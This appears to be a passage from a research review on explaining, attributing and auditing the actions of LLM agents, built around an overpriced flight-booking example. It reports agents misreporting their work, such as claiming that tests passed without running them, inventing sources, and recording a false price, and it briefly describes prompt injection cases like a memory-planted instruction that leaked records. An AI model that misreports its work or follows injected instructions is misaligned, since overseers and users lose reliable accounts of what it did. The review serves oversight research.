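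The check for single predictions, by contrast, gives a score that depends on the explanations themselves, so a different explanation method can get a different score, although a stable ranking can still be wrong. When Chaduvula and colleagues extended the packet to agents, they largely replaced this test of the explanation with tests of the agent.

Their own scheme blurs the two. It lists the intent-alignment rubric under grounding, the criterion for how an explanation is linked to evidence. But an agent can ignore what a customer wants while an explanation of that run quotes the log perfectly. The scheme also counts rubric statistics for failed and successful runs as evidence of reliability, but even a very accurate statistic about 50 runs couldn't show that the explanation of one of them is correct.

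Chaduvula and colleagues proposed the replay checks, but their experiments include no replay results and no invariants. So nobody has yet shown that a complete packet for an agent helps people tell good explanations from bad ones.

The same tools could test an explanation's claims. An explanation that repeated the "$60 more" would fail the invariant just as the note does. The claim that the fare rose would fail a comparison with steps 2 and 4, which both show $350. A developer could also generate several explanations from the same trace and check whether they all attribute the error to the same step, which would be the closest equivalent to the stability test for feature rankings.

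All of this tests whether the explanation is faithful to the trace. Testing whether the note caused the agent to make the booking requires an experiment in which someone changes the note.

### What the log has to contain

A developer can't replay a run, or check an explanation against it, without having saved the right things at the time. The minimum is roughly this:

- the exact text the model read before each step, including the standing instructions
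- the definition of every tool the agent could use
- the arguments of each tool call and everything the tool returned, including errors
- every change to the agent's memory
- the model version and its sampling settings.

A log needs the agent's standing instructions as well as its tool calls. Suppose those instructions, written by the airline, told the agent to quote every price relative to the cheapest flight that day. Then "$60 more" would be what the airline had asked for, and preventing the next overpriced booking would mean rewriting the instructions. A log without them would look the same whether the agent had followed instructions or miscalculated, and a developer might spend weeks trying to improve the model's arithmetic.

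A log that omits tool definitions or memory changes can hide causes in the same way. The model might have read in the search tool's description that results already show price differences, or in a note saved months earlier that this customer doesn't mind paying extra. If the log omits the model version, a replay next month may test a different model without anyone noticing. Hashes and signatures protect only what is in the file, so an incomplete log can still have a valid signature.

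Raza and colleagues sensibly want developers to decide before deployment what to record, in which format, and how long to keep it. They hold that anything able to influence later behaviour should be observable to the people who need it, with restrictions for privacy and security. Those restrictions can conflict with replay. The paper's sample packet records an input image only as a hash. An auditor could use the hash to confirm that a stored copy is genuine but couldn't recover a deleted image from it, so replaying the run requires someone to keep the original.

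### From records to responsibility

The standing instructions in the example also shift the fault from the company that built the model to the airline. Provenance, a record of where something came from and what shaped it, is meant to settle disputes about fault. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that nobody can assign responsibility for an agent's harm without provenance, because the harm often comes from a combination of parts that each passed inspection. They want provenance to measure each party's contribution, trace that contribution to verified records, and be available during the run so that someone can still intervene.

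Their central definition is the causal contribution of a party p to a harm ω in a trajectory τ:

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

The last term is the probability of the harm in an alternative trajectory without p's relevant decisions, with everything else held fixed as far as that makes sense. Say the agent breaks the customer's limit in 90% of attempts with the airline's instruction and in 20% without it. The airline's contribution is then 0.7. (Taken literally, the first probability is 1 once the trajectory includes the overpriced booking, so a practical estimate has to start from an earlier point in the run.)

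Hu and colleagues derive responsibility from contribution by adding a condition about knowledge. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to its contribution if a reasonably informed person in its position could have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as regulators or certifiers, that could have closed the gap but didn't. A table of which party built or maintains each component links the technical causes to people.

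The formula works poorly when either of two causes would be enough to produce the error. Suppose the instruction always leads to the wrong figure, and the model would make the same error without it. Removing either cause alone changes nothing, so the formula gives the airline and the model's developer a contribution of zero each and assigns all the responsibility to institutions. Shapley values would split the contribution equally between the two, because they also count what each cause adds when the other is absent.

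Hu and colleagues call κ a theoretical anchor that no one observes directly. They expect people to approximate it from traces, permissions, replays and experiments that remove components. Before that, developers would have to document how the components depend on one another, and the organisations involved would have to agree on their obligations. Hu and colleagues concede that all this adds costs and could favour large companies, but they argue that a lack of trust holds agents back more than a lack of capability does. That may be right, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the records for small companies.

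The proof of concept is narrower than the theory. It tests monitors that estimate the risk that an agent's run will soon fail. A language model first writes a parser, which converts logs from each benchmark into a common format with fields for metadata, the observation, the action, the tool, its arguments, the result and the status. This format has no separate field for the model's full context or the tool definitions, so it wouldn't be enough to replay a run. The system then represents each step by its words, weighted by how distinctive they are, and assigns the step to one of a learned set of event types. The monitors take the sequence of events up to the current step as input. During training, a partial run counts as a warning case if the run ends in failure within a fixed number of steps of that point.

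On four benchmarks, covering web browsing, customer service, specialised skills and command-line work, all the trained monitors ranked risky moments much better than chance and better than a language model with no training on the task. One version compresses its behaviour into a small set of states that a person can inspect. In the web-browsing runs, one state corresponds to a badly aimed search query. It covers 643 partial runs, has a failure risk of 0.51, and typically occurs about a quarter of the way through a run.

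This is better evidence that failure can be predicted than it is for Hu and colleagues' claim that causal contribution can be estimated while an agent is running. Estimating κ requires removing a party's component to see whether the outcome changes, and the experiments did not do this. The paper blames the badly aimed search on the developer of the search skill, for not specifying its boundaries, but the query might equally reflect a difficult task or a model that misinterpreted the request. The monitor's output doesn't distinguish these causes, so assigning blame relies on a person's interpretation.

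Early warnings could still be useful, since an operator can pause a risky run before the agent does something irreversible. The flight change would be hard for this kind of monitor to catch. A lookup, a search, a note and a booking are all routine, and a method based on distinctive words can't detect that the note should have contained 130 instead of 60.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on both records and explanations, but as of December 2026 only the rule on explanations formally applies. Under the European Commission's *Article 12* text, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems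 covered by the product laws in Annex I. Article 86, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most Annex III systems. A person may request a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places this right in Chapter IX, which the postponement doesn't cover, so it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Its practical effect is uncertain because the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed. A flight-booking agent would probably fall outside both articles. Even for the systems they cover, Article 12 does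 not expressly require the full model context, and Article 86 does not expressly require evidence that would let the person check the explanation.

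## How can a long trace become an account people can check?

The easiest account of a run to obtain is the one the agent writes itself. In the flight example, this is the message at step 5, where the agent tells the customer that the change was successful. The message is true, but it leaves out the price. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared closing messages like this with the logs from 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents (agents that write and test software). On average, a message referred to about 9% of the actions in the log. Some of this is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical message made four claims. But agents also claimed some things that the log didn't support. In one message, the agent stated that all tests had passed, although it had only searched through the test files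 and never run them. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its message tended to match the planned steps instead of the ones it took.

Vineis and colleagues instead build the account from the trace after the run ends. Their method produces a structured report for anyone who wants to check the details and a short narrative for end users. The narrative is based on the report, so a reader who doubts a sentence can follow it back to the report and then to the trace.

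### Building the ledger

First, software converts any agent's trace into a standard sequence of steps. It sorts the contents of each step into six types: the user's query, tool inputs, tool outputs, reflections, errors and the final response. This separates what the agent wrote, such as a note or the values it passed to a tool, from what the tools returned.

Next, a language model splits the user's goal into the ledger's requirements, each small enough to check on its own. The software can add requirements as new subgoals come up, but in the experiments it wrote the full list from the user's request before it looked at any steps.

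The model then goes through the run and proposes three values for every requirement at every step:

- commitment (β): whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as met
- internal evidence (εint): whether something the agent wrote supports it
- external evidence (εext): whether something the tools returned supports it.

Each value is either "satisfied" or "open".

The model can't mark anything "satisfied" without pointing to a specific item in the trace. Ordinary code checks that the item exists and is the right kind, so a tool's output can't count as internal evidence. The code discards any update that fails. An optional check tests whether the item's content implies the requirement. Without it, a pointer to a real but irrelevant search result could pass.

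A fixed rule then turns the three values into a label, γ = f(β, εint, εext). There are eight combinations:

| Agent acts as if requirement is met | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully Grounded | Concordant |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self Grounded | Concordant |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally Grounded | Concordant |
| No | No | No | Genuine Gap | Concordant |
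| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | Mismatch |
| No | Yes | No | Missed Internal Evidence | Mismatch |
| No | No | Yes | Missed External Evidence | Mismatch |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed Recognition | Mismatch |

In the last stage, a language model writes a short explanation of each step and a summary of the whole run. It receives only the structured report, and its instructions restrict it to what the report contains. A language model also reads the trace at the start, and ordinary code handles the processing in between. The code can guarantee that a label follows from the three values, but not that the model got those values right.

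### A false note counts as support

One requirement is that the change costs less than $100 extra. After step 1, the agent has only looked up the booking. It has no evidence that the requirement is met and isn't acting as if it is, so the label is Genuine Gap.

After step 3, the agent next makes the booking call, so it is acting as if the requirement is met. Its own note, "$60 more", implies an extra cost below $100, so the internal evidence is "satisfied". The fares of $220 and $350 are $130 apart, so no tool output shows that the limit is met, and the external evidence stays "open". The label is therefore Self Grounded, which the scheme counts as concordant.

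The missing support is still visible in the ledger's external column, but an auditor who looked only at the mismatches would miss it. It generally makes sense to treat self-grounded requirements as concordant. If a user asks for an alphabetical list, for example, the agent can sort it without any tool confirming the result. A price limit is different because it depends on facts that only the tools can supply.

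Oddly, the rule also gives the overpriced booking a better label because the agent wrote down a false reason for it. If the agent had made the same booking without writing a note, the label would have been Ungrounded, which is a mismatch.

The deeper problem is that this scheme treats evidence only as present or absent. The two fares show that the requirement was not met, but the scheme marks it "open", as it would if the trace merely failed to show that the requirement was met. The external column would look the same if the agent had never looked up the original fare, although the agent would then need another lookup, whereas here it needed to subtract the right number. The method doesn't judge whether the agent was right, but finding this contradiction takes no outside knowledge because both fares are in the trace.

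A third status, "contradicted", would be an obvious addition. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that includes one, marking each task requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. But the researchers set these marks by hand to match the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick, as the flight's price limit would have. The new status would help only if something does the subtraction, such as the invariant in the flight's Minimal Explanation Packet.

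### Comparison with human reconstructions

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of agents that answered questions by searching the web, running code and reading documents. They built two of the agents and ran both on 116 questions from the GAIA benchmark and 100 from another benchmark, HotpotQA. The other 116 traces came from TRAIL, a public collection of agent traces with human-labelled errors, and covered the same GAIA questions. Both of their agents used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, which also generated all the explanations.

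For 32 of the traces, a person read the original and filled in the ledger by hand. The score for a generated report is the share of the person's entries that it reproduces:

NFI = (entries matched, summed over steps) / (entries in the human version, summed over steps)

NFI stands for "normalized faithfulness of the intermediate representation", and an entry is one requirement at one step. The full method averaged 0.816. With direct prompting, the same model averaged 0.061 when given the same trace, list of requirements and blank form and asked to fill in everything at once. These averages cover 63 reports because one of the 32 attempts at direct prompting failed.

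The gap is this large largely because the matching was strict. An entry counted only if every part was correct, including the commitment, both kinds of evidence, the pointers, the label and the change since the previous step. In the full method, code computes the label and the change, so they are correct whenever the values behind them are. The prompted model had to produce every part itself.

The study's other results suggest that 0.061 is a poor measure of how much the prompted model's reports captured. A human rater judged 87% of the narratives written from those reports to be at least partly faithful to the original trace, which would be hard to explain if the reports had captured only 6% of what happened.

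The reference also uses the researchers' own form, so a different kind of report could describe a run well and have no score on this measure. The paper gives no figures for agreement between annotators, so we don't know how closely a second person would have matched the first. If two people would agree on only 85% of entries, 0.816 is about as good as anyone could expect. The comparison does show that, with a small model, building the ledger in stages works much better than asking for it in one prompt. A stronger model might fill in the form far better.

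The method scored 0.644 on the TRAIL traces, compared with 0.904 and 0.842 on traces from the two agents that the researchers built. This is probably because the TRAIL traces mostly record the agent's reasoning and don't show explicit calls to external tools, which leaves little to put in the external column. They were also the only traces from somebody else's agent. Length can't be the reason, because all eight TRAIL traces in this comparison had ten steps or fewer. Eight traces are too few to be sure, but 0.644 may be a better guide than 0.816 to how the method would do on logs that weren't designed for it.

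In all of these tasks, the agent had to find the answer to a question. The method sorts requirements into information that the answer must contain and conditions on its format or structure. A spending limit on a booking doesn't fit well into either group, and no experiment has tested the method on agents that change bookings or spend money.

### How people rated the narratives

The human evaluation covered three kinds of narrative: those from the full method, those the same narrator wrote from reports the model had filled in with one prompt, and those the model wrote when a single prompt asked it to explain the raw trace. The table shows the share rated positively, counting "partially agree" as positive for faithfulness.

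| Criterion | Full method (32) | Report from one prompt, same narrator (31) | Raw trace, one prompt (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the trace | 100% | 87% | 48% |
| Exhaustive | 94% | 48% | 70% |
| Well written | 94% | 87% | 57% |
| Good overall | 97% | 55% | 22% |

The last column covers only the narratives that a language-model judge also rated. Across all 26 narratives of that kind, 31% were good overall.

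The most worrying figures in that column are 70% and 48%. Most narratives from raw traces seemed to cover everything important, but about half were unfaithful to the run. An end user doesn't have time to read the trace, so they would see a narrative that seems complete and have no way of noticing its errors.

On the 26 traces with both kinds of narrative, the full method won 80 of 104 comparisons with this approach across the four criteria, tied 23 and lost one. Chance is unlikely to explain that lead. Rater bias is a bigger concern, because the paper doesn't mention hiding from the rater which method produced each narrative.

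Direct prompting also failed to produce any narrative for 99 of the 548 traces, even after 20 attempts each. The full method never failed, partly because it handles each trace step by step. Some of the failures occurred because the trace was too long for the researchers' free Gemini plan, so a paid plan might have avoided them.

### Using a language model as the grader

Rating hundreds of narratives by hand is slow, so Vineis and colleagues compared a language-model judge's ratings with human ones, then used the judge to rate the rest. The judge's ratings were much too lenient. Of the 33 narratives that people rated as poor overall, the judge rated 11 as poor, including three of the 18 from raw traces.

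This leniency probably makes the new method look less impressive than it is. On a four-category scale of overall quality, human raters put its narratives 1.35 categories above those from raw traces, whereas the judge put them only 0.62 above on the larger set. The judge gave both narratives the same rating in about half of its 416 comparisons.

The judge did better on faithfulness, where it could compare each narrative with the full method's structured report. It rejected 14 of the 16 narratives that people had rated unfaithful to the trace, but the published percentages imply that it also rejected 20 that people had accepted. The test favours the full method, because the judge checked that method's narratives against the report they came from. The judge accepted 31 of the full method's 32 narratives. It rejected 16 of the 31 based on the prompted model's reports, while people had rejected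 only four of them.

Other studies have found similar leniency. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model check agents' claims against their logs. In a sample of 99 claims, the model judged 67% to be supported, while a person judged 36% to be supported, so they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), three model judges graded explanations of software failures. They agreed well with people about whether an explanation gave the cause and suggested a useful action, but they passed about 90% for brevity, while people passed 58%. *XAI-Arena* (2026) notes that judges' ratings correlate moderately to strongly with human ratings in many other tasks, such as summarisation, but that researchers had paid little attention to the quality of XAI explanations.

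The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied explanations of decisions made by fixed rules, such as who can get public housing. In one case, a family had too much in savings and investments and also owned a suitable home, either of which alone would have disqualified them. The explanation mentioned only the savings and investments. It was correct, but if the family had acted on it, they would have been turned down again.

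Three judges rated 2,800 such explanations. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, they gave high marks to between 84% and 89% of the explanations, and their ratings barely separated the useful ones from the useless ones. Their AUROC, the chance that a useful explanation gets a higher rating than a useless one, was between 0.56 and 0.62, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request approved, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.97 and the worst 0.67.

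These were rule systems with exact answers, which an agent's run rarely has. Still, the same problem arises when the airline's instructions and the model's arithmetic would each have been enough to cause the error. An explanation that blames only one of them is true, but fixing that one alone would not prevent the error. A judge should therefore also have to say whether the proposed fix would have prevented the booking, although only a rerun could confirm the answer.

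### Do these accounts help their readers?

A narrative can be rated highly without helping the people who read it. The raters in Vineis and colleagues' study compared narratives with traces and reports that an ordinary user would never open. Nobody tested whether a user who read only the narrative could predict what the agent would do next time, correct its mistake, or decide whether to accept its answer.

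In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, the outline of a research workshop, Ehsan, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2026) start from who needs an explanation and why. They want users to understand the chain of actions an agent could set off, the risks involved, and why the agent takes so long to respond. An account written after the run comes too late for most of this. For example, the airline's customer needed to hear about the $130 before step 4. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) propose that agents explain their actions, their uncertainty and how they coordinate, and that users choose which explanations to see and when. Both papers describe what explanations should do but don't test their proposals.

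The most encouraging results came from experiments that asked people a specific question about a run. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, asked ten technical and ten non-technical people to diagnose failed runs of a coding agent. The technical group's accuracy in finding the root cause was 42% with raw traces, 68% with an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and 89% with a structured report that had a diagram, an explanation and suggested fixes. For the non-technical group, the figures were 18%, 52% and 76%. But Joshi built the reporting system, and the reports stated a cause and a fix, so participants could take their answers partly from the reports.

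Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, changed how an agent's run is displayed without adding an explanation of what went wrong. Twenty people answered multiple-choice questions about excerpts from coding agents' runs. With an interactive diagram of the steps, they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the ordinary log. In separate interviews, developers said they distrusted summaries written by the agent, which often described actions without evidence, and preferred to see what the agent had done.

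Joshi's participants knew that the run had failed, and many of the multiple-choice questions pointed them towards an error. The airline's customer would have no such hint. Noticing that something is wrong seems much harder than explaining a known failure.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this harder task with an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. In an early study, they compared a flowchart of the agent's actions, a summary with citations, and a list of requirements and assumptions. Twelve people recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the list. Each display came with different questions, so these figures are only a rough guide. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flight run also looks reasonable if a narrative describes it as looking up the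 booking, comparing fares and choosing the flight the customer asked for.

The researchers then built the display with ticks, question marks and crosses, and linked each requirement to the relevant parts of the trace. Of everything people have tested, this display most resembles the structured report of Vineis and colleagues. Another 12 participants each judged four answers with the new display and four with the agent's standard one. Two answers in each set of four were wrong.

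Overall accuracy rose from 73% with the standard display to 77% with the new one, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two correct answers with the standard display and none with the new one. So the new display didn't help them catch more errors. It did make them faster at recognising the errors they caught (230 seconds instead of 271), but their average confidence when they missed an error rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

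The study had only 12 participants, so it can't rule out a real improvement in accuracy. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. The rise in confidence is just as uncertain statistically, but it is plausible because a column of green ticks is reassuring, even when the ticks repeat the agent's own claims, as they did here.

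People are also confident without an explanation. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that was set up to make mistakes sometimes. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 mistakes that got past the automatic checks, although they knew that the checks covered just the basics. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

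Few airline customers will spend ten minutes checking a message that says their change was successful. Showing them the old and new fares side by side before the agent books would probably help them more.

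## Which earlier part of the run led to an action?

A report built from a trace can show that the agent booked the noon flight without support for the price limit, but not how strongly the request, the fares or the note pushed it towards booking. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this with the model's own probabilities. It divides a run into components, each a single action or observation, such as a user message, a tool result, a retrieved memory or a note. It then scores each component by how much it raised the probability of a later action. These scores concern one action in one run, whereas SHAP applied to rubric flags could only summarise many runs.

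The method works even when nothing has gone wrong. Qian and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks about a delayed parcel and gets a refund instead of an update. No tool reports an error and the customer may be delighted, so a search for errors would find nothing. The agent's memory contains a record that earlier refunds earned high ratings.

### Revealing the run one component at a time

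Suppose a developer wants to explain an action a, and components C1 to Cn came before it. The developer shows the model only C1 and computes the probability that it would take action a next. The developer then adds C2, computes the probability again, and continues to the end. The model never gets to choose a different action. After component i, the score is

ψi = log p(a | C1, ..., Ci)

and the credit for that component, its temporal gain, is

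gi = ψi − ψi−1

The logarithm is 0 when the action is certain and becomes more negative as the action becomes less likely. A rise of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

Here are the scores for the booking call in the flight example, with invented log-probabilities:

| Component revealed | Log-probability of the booking call | Probability | Temporal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | −12 | 0.0006% | none |
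| Booking record ($220) | −11 | 0.002% | 1 |
| Flight list ($290 and $350) | −4 | 1.8% | 7 |
| Note ("$60 more") | −1 | 37% | 3 |

The request has no gain here because there is no earlier score to subtract. In practice, the agent's standing instructions usually come before the request, so the request would have a gain too.

The flight list scores highest, although the error is in the note. One likely reason is that the booking call has to include the noon flight's number, which the agent could hardly have guessed before the search returned it. The log-probability of a call is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a component that supplies a specific value can get a large gain even if it had little effect on the decision to book. If the note had correctly said "$130 more", the flight list would still have scored 7, because the method computes that score before it reveals the note.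 Temporal gain measures how much each component raised the probability of the call, so the component with the highest score may not be the source of the error.

The ranking also depends on using logarithms. The flight list ranks ahead of the note because it multiplies the probability of the booking by about 1,100, while the note multiplies it by about 20. In percentage points, the note would come first, because it adds about 35 and the flight list adds about 2. Logarithms are practical because a long tool call has such a low probability that most differences would be too small to see without them. But a developer who wants to know what made a possible booking probable might prefer percentage points.

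### Narrowing it down to a sentence

A tool result can run to several pages, so Qian and colleagues go on to score the sentences inside the components with the highest gains. They use two measures. The drop is what the action loses when someone removes a sentence s, and the hold is how well that sentence supports the action by itself:

Drop(s) = log p(a | context) − log p(a | context without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | context)

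The context here runs from the start of the run to the end of the component that contains the sentence. The final score is the sum of the two measures. Since the full context appears once with a plus and once with a minus, it cancels out:

Drop(s) + Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | context without s)

The method therefore compares how likely the action is given only the sentence with how likely it is given everything except the sentence. Estimating the first is an unusual task for a model, because it has to predict a booking call from one line of text, without a customer or a request. Sentences that share words with the action have an advantage. In the flight list, the line with the noon flight's number would probably score highest. The line with the $290 morning fare, which the agent wrongly used in its subtraction, would probably score low because it describes a different flight.

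In the most interesting of the paper's real runs, a family's financial assistant was instructed to be extremely frugal. It advised the user to look for a cheaper laptop, but the user bought an expensive gaming laptop and reported a month later that it had saved money and brought in extra income. When the user then asked about a $1,000 office chair, the assistant recommended buying it. The user's report about the laptop had the highest component score, and its highest-scoring sentence said that the laptop had "helped me earn $800". Qian and colleagues conclude that the agent may have generalised too much from one success. That is plausible, although the score shows only that the report made the recommendation more likely.

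In another run, an agent searched for an academic report, failed to find it, claimed to have used "alternative sources", and wrote a training manual supposedly based on the report's findings. The method gave its highest score to the user's prompt, which had described those findings, rather than to any search result. This is a good use of the method because the result gives an auditor a reason to doubt what the agent said about its sources.

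The quantitative evidence is thin. The paper covers eight runs, seven of which the researchers designed. Five people marked the sentences they thought most likely to have contributed to each action, and the researchers kept only the sentences that all five had marked. The paper's method ranked one of these sentences first 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for a method that uses only the effect of removing a sentence. Those percentages fit 15 and 13 out of 16 components, a difference of only two. The test also covered only sentences inside components that the paper's method had already selected. The paper gives no figure for how often the method selected the right component, which is the harder and more important part of the task.

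### A larger test

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) test this choice in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. Their benchmark contains 1,351 runs from three collections that other researchers built to test agents' safety. One of these, AgentDojo, hides malicious instructions in the text that tools return. In each run, the benchmark marks one action or refusal as the behaviour to explain and labels one earlier component as its primary cause. A tool call and its result count as a single component.

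Some of the unsafe actions are also labeled with chains of other components. An attack chain shows how an attacker's influence spread through the run, and an execution chain shows the steps the agent took to carry out the harmful act. In one example, the primary cause of a banking records leak is an instruction stored in the agent's long-term memory, and the tool calls between that instruction and the leak form the execution chain.

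Chen and colleagues compared temporal gain, which they call incremental attribution, with leave-one-out scoring. Leave-one-out starts from everything that came before the action and removes one component at a time:

LOO(Ci) = [log p(a | all components) − log p(a | all except Ci)] / number of tokens in a

Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't change the ranking within a run. The computation required grows with the length of the run. *AttriBoT* (2024), a paper on reducing this computation, points out that the model has to process the context once in full and once more for each part removed.

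The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled primary cause first. The last column gives the score of a rule that always names the component just before the action. This score is not in the paper and is calculated from the benchmark's distance table.

| Behaviour to explain | Runs | Temporal gain | Leave-one-out | Always the previous component (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action that serves the user's task | 409 | 0.621 | 0.372 | 0.286 |
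| Unsafe action | 531 | 0.341 | 0.541 | 0.356 |
| Safety refusal | 409 | 0.154 | 0.697 | 0.501 |
| All | 1,349 | 0.369 | 0.537 | 0.379 |

(The results leave out two of the 1,351 runs.)

The rule would be right in 511 of 1,349 cases (0.379), slightly better than temporal gain. Temporal gain finds the cause more than twice as often as the rule does for actions that serve the user's task, but for refusals, a developer would do far better to look at the previous component than to compute temporal gains. Leave-one-out beats the rule for all three behaviours.

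Its advantage over temporal gain depends entirely on where the cause is. These figures combine the three behaviours, again by calculation from the published table:

| Position of the primary cause | Runs | Temporal gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the action | 511 | 0.454 | 0.924 |
| Further back | 838 | 0.317 | 0.301 |

When the cause is further back, both methods miss it more than two-thirds of the time. People reading the trace most need help with these runs, because a cause right next to the action is easy to find by eye.

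Some of the successes are also trivial. In 117 of the runs with an adjacent cause, the agent was serving the user's task, and usually only the standing instructions and the user's request came before the action. Both methods got all of these right, and Chen and colleagues sensibly treat them as a calibration check. On the remaining task-serving actions, temporal gain scored 0.469 and leave-one-out scored 0.120. When the cause was distant, leave-one-out did better on unsafe actions (0.368 against 0.301) and refusals (0.446 against 0.127).

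The results for chains are also mixed. Averaged over the runs that have them, leave-one-out placed 77% of an execution chain's components in its top three, compared with 42% for temporal gain. For attack chains, temporal gain did better, with 37% against 23%. Chen and colleagues describe chains as consistently harder to recover than primary causes, but their figures don't really support this, because the two tasks use different measures and leave-one-out did well on execution chains, which contain only about 1.5 components on average.

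### Why the two scores disagree

Temporal gain and leave-one-out give the component just before the action the same score, apart from the division by length, because removing that component from the full context leaves exactly the context that temporal gain used one step earlier. The methods can therefore disagree only because of how they score earlier components. In more than half of the 511 runs where the cause came just before the action, temporal gain must have scored an earlier component higher than the cause.

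The usual reason for such disagreements is overlapping evidence. Suppose the agent's note about the noon flight also repeats the flight's number. The temporal gains stay as they were. With some more invented numbers, leave-one-out might give this result, starting from a log-probability of −1 for the full context:

| Component | Temporal gain | Log-probability of the booking without it | Leave-one-out, before dividing by length |
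|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | none | −3 | 2 |
| Booking record | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Flight list | 7 | −2 | 1 |
| Note | 3 | −4 | 3 |

The note now comes first. The flight list's score falls from 7 to 1 because the agent can take the flight number from the note. Temporal gain measures what a component added when it arrived, whereas leave-one-out measures what the agent would lack without it when it acts. If two components contain the same information, temporal gain assigns the gain to the one that came first, and leave-one-out may assign no importance to either. Hu and colleagues' measure of causal contribution shares this weakness of leave-one-out.

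This probably explains why leave-one-out did so badly on task-serving actions with a distant cause. Agents tend to restate the user's request in their plans and tool calls, so removing the original request changes little. Refusals may show the opposite pattern. If an attacker builds up to a harmful request over several messages, the early messages could already make a refusal much more likely, and so have large temporal gains. By the end, the agent might still refuse if any one of them were removed, so leave-one-out would give most of the credit to the final request.

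*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) shows the weakness of leave-one-out outside agents, in language models that classify documents. It compares leave-one-out with its own method, which reads the model's attention weights, on 3,279 questions for which people had marked the relevant passages. When deleting a single marked passage clearly lowered the probability of the model's answer, leave-one-out was only 1.2 points behind on one model and 4.6 on another. When no single deletion did so, for instance because the document repeated the evidence, it was 20 to 42 points behind. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, a team in which every agent has an identical clone and leave-one-out gives none of them credit.

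Removing a component can also give it too much credit. According to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), removing the question disrupts the model's output whatever the supporting evidence contains, so the question may get most of the credit. The customer's request in the flight example could score highly for the same reason, but saying that the agent booked a flight because the customer asked for one explains little.

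Neither method works well for evidence that matters only in combination. To refuse the noon flight for the right reason, the agent would need both the $220 and the $350. Temporal gain would give nearly all the credit to the flight list because it arrived second, while leave-one-out would give each component credit for the whole effect. Shapley values would divide the credit by averaging over different orders of the evidence, whereas temporal gain uses only the order in which things happened. *AgentSHAP* (2025) calculates Shapley values for the tools available to an agent.

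### What counts as the cause

All the benchmark scores measure agreement with labels that a language model helped write. Ordinary code checked that each labelled cause existed and came before the action. Another language-model step reviewed whether the labels made sense, and rejected labels went back for another round of automatic repair. Chen and colleagues state early in their paper that people verified the annotations, but their description of the checking process includes no human step and no figures for agreement between people. They acknowledge that some runs may have other plausible explanations.

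The more basic difficulty is the rule that every run has exactly one primary cause. Chen and colleagues adopted it because an unordered list of causes would be more ambiguous and make the labels less consistent. But the flight booking depended on the request, the flight list and the note, and it isn't obvious which is primary. The customer's request explains why the agent was looking at the noon flight, the list explains how it could book that flight, and the note explains why it thought the price was acceptable.

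Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, pair each action with a question, which determines the earlier part of the run to look for. Suppose an airline's agent cancels a reservation. If an auditor asks which policy governed the cancellation, the answer is a clause in the standing instructions, but if the auditor asks where the reservation number came from, the answer is the customer's message. Their benchmark has 1,396 such questions about policies, the origin of particular values, the spread of failures, and unsafe behaviour.

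Even a specific question doesn't always have one answer. Each question in this benchmark has a single labelled source, but for 17.6% of the labels, at least one of the two reviewers flagged another source as also plausible. The reviewers then discussed these cases and agreed on one source for each. If the labels of Chen and colleagues are similarly debatable, the small gap between temporal gain and the previous-component rule means very little, though the much larger gap between temporal gain and leave-one-out is harder to dismiss.

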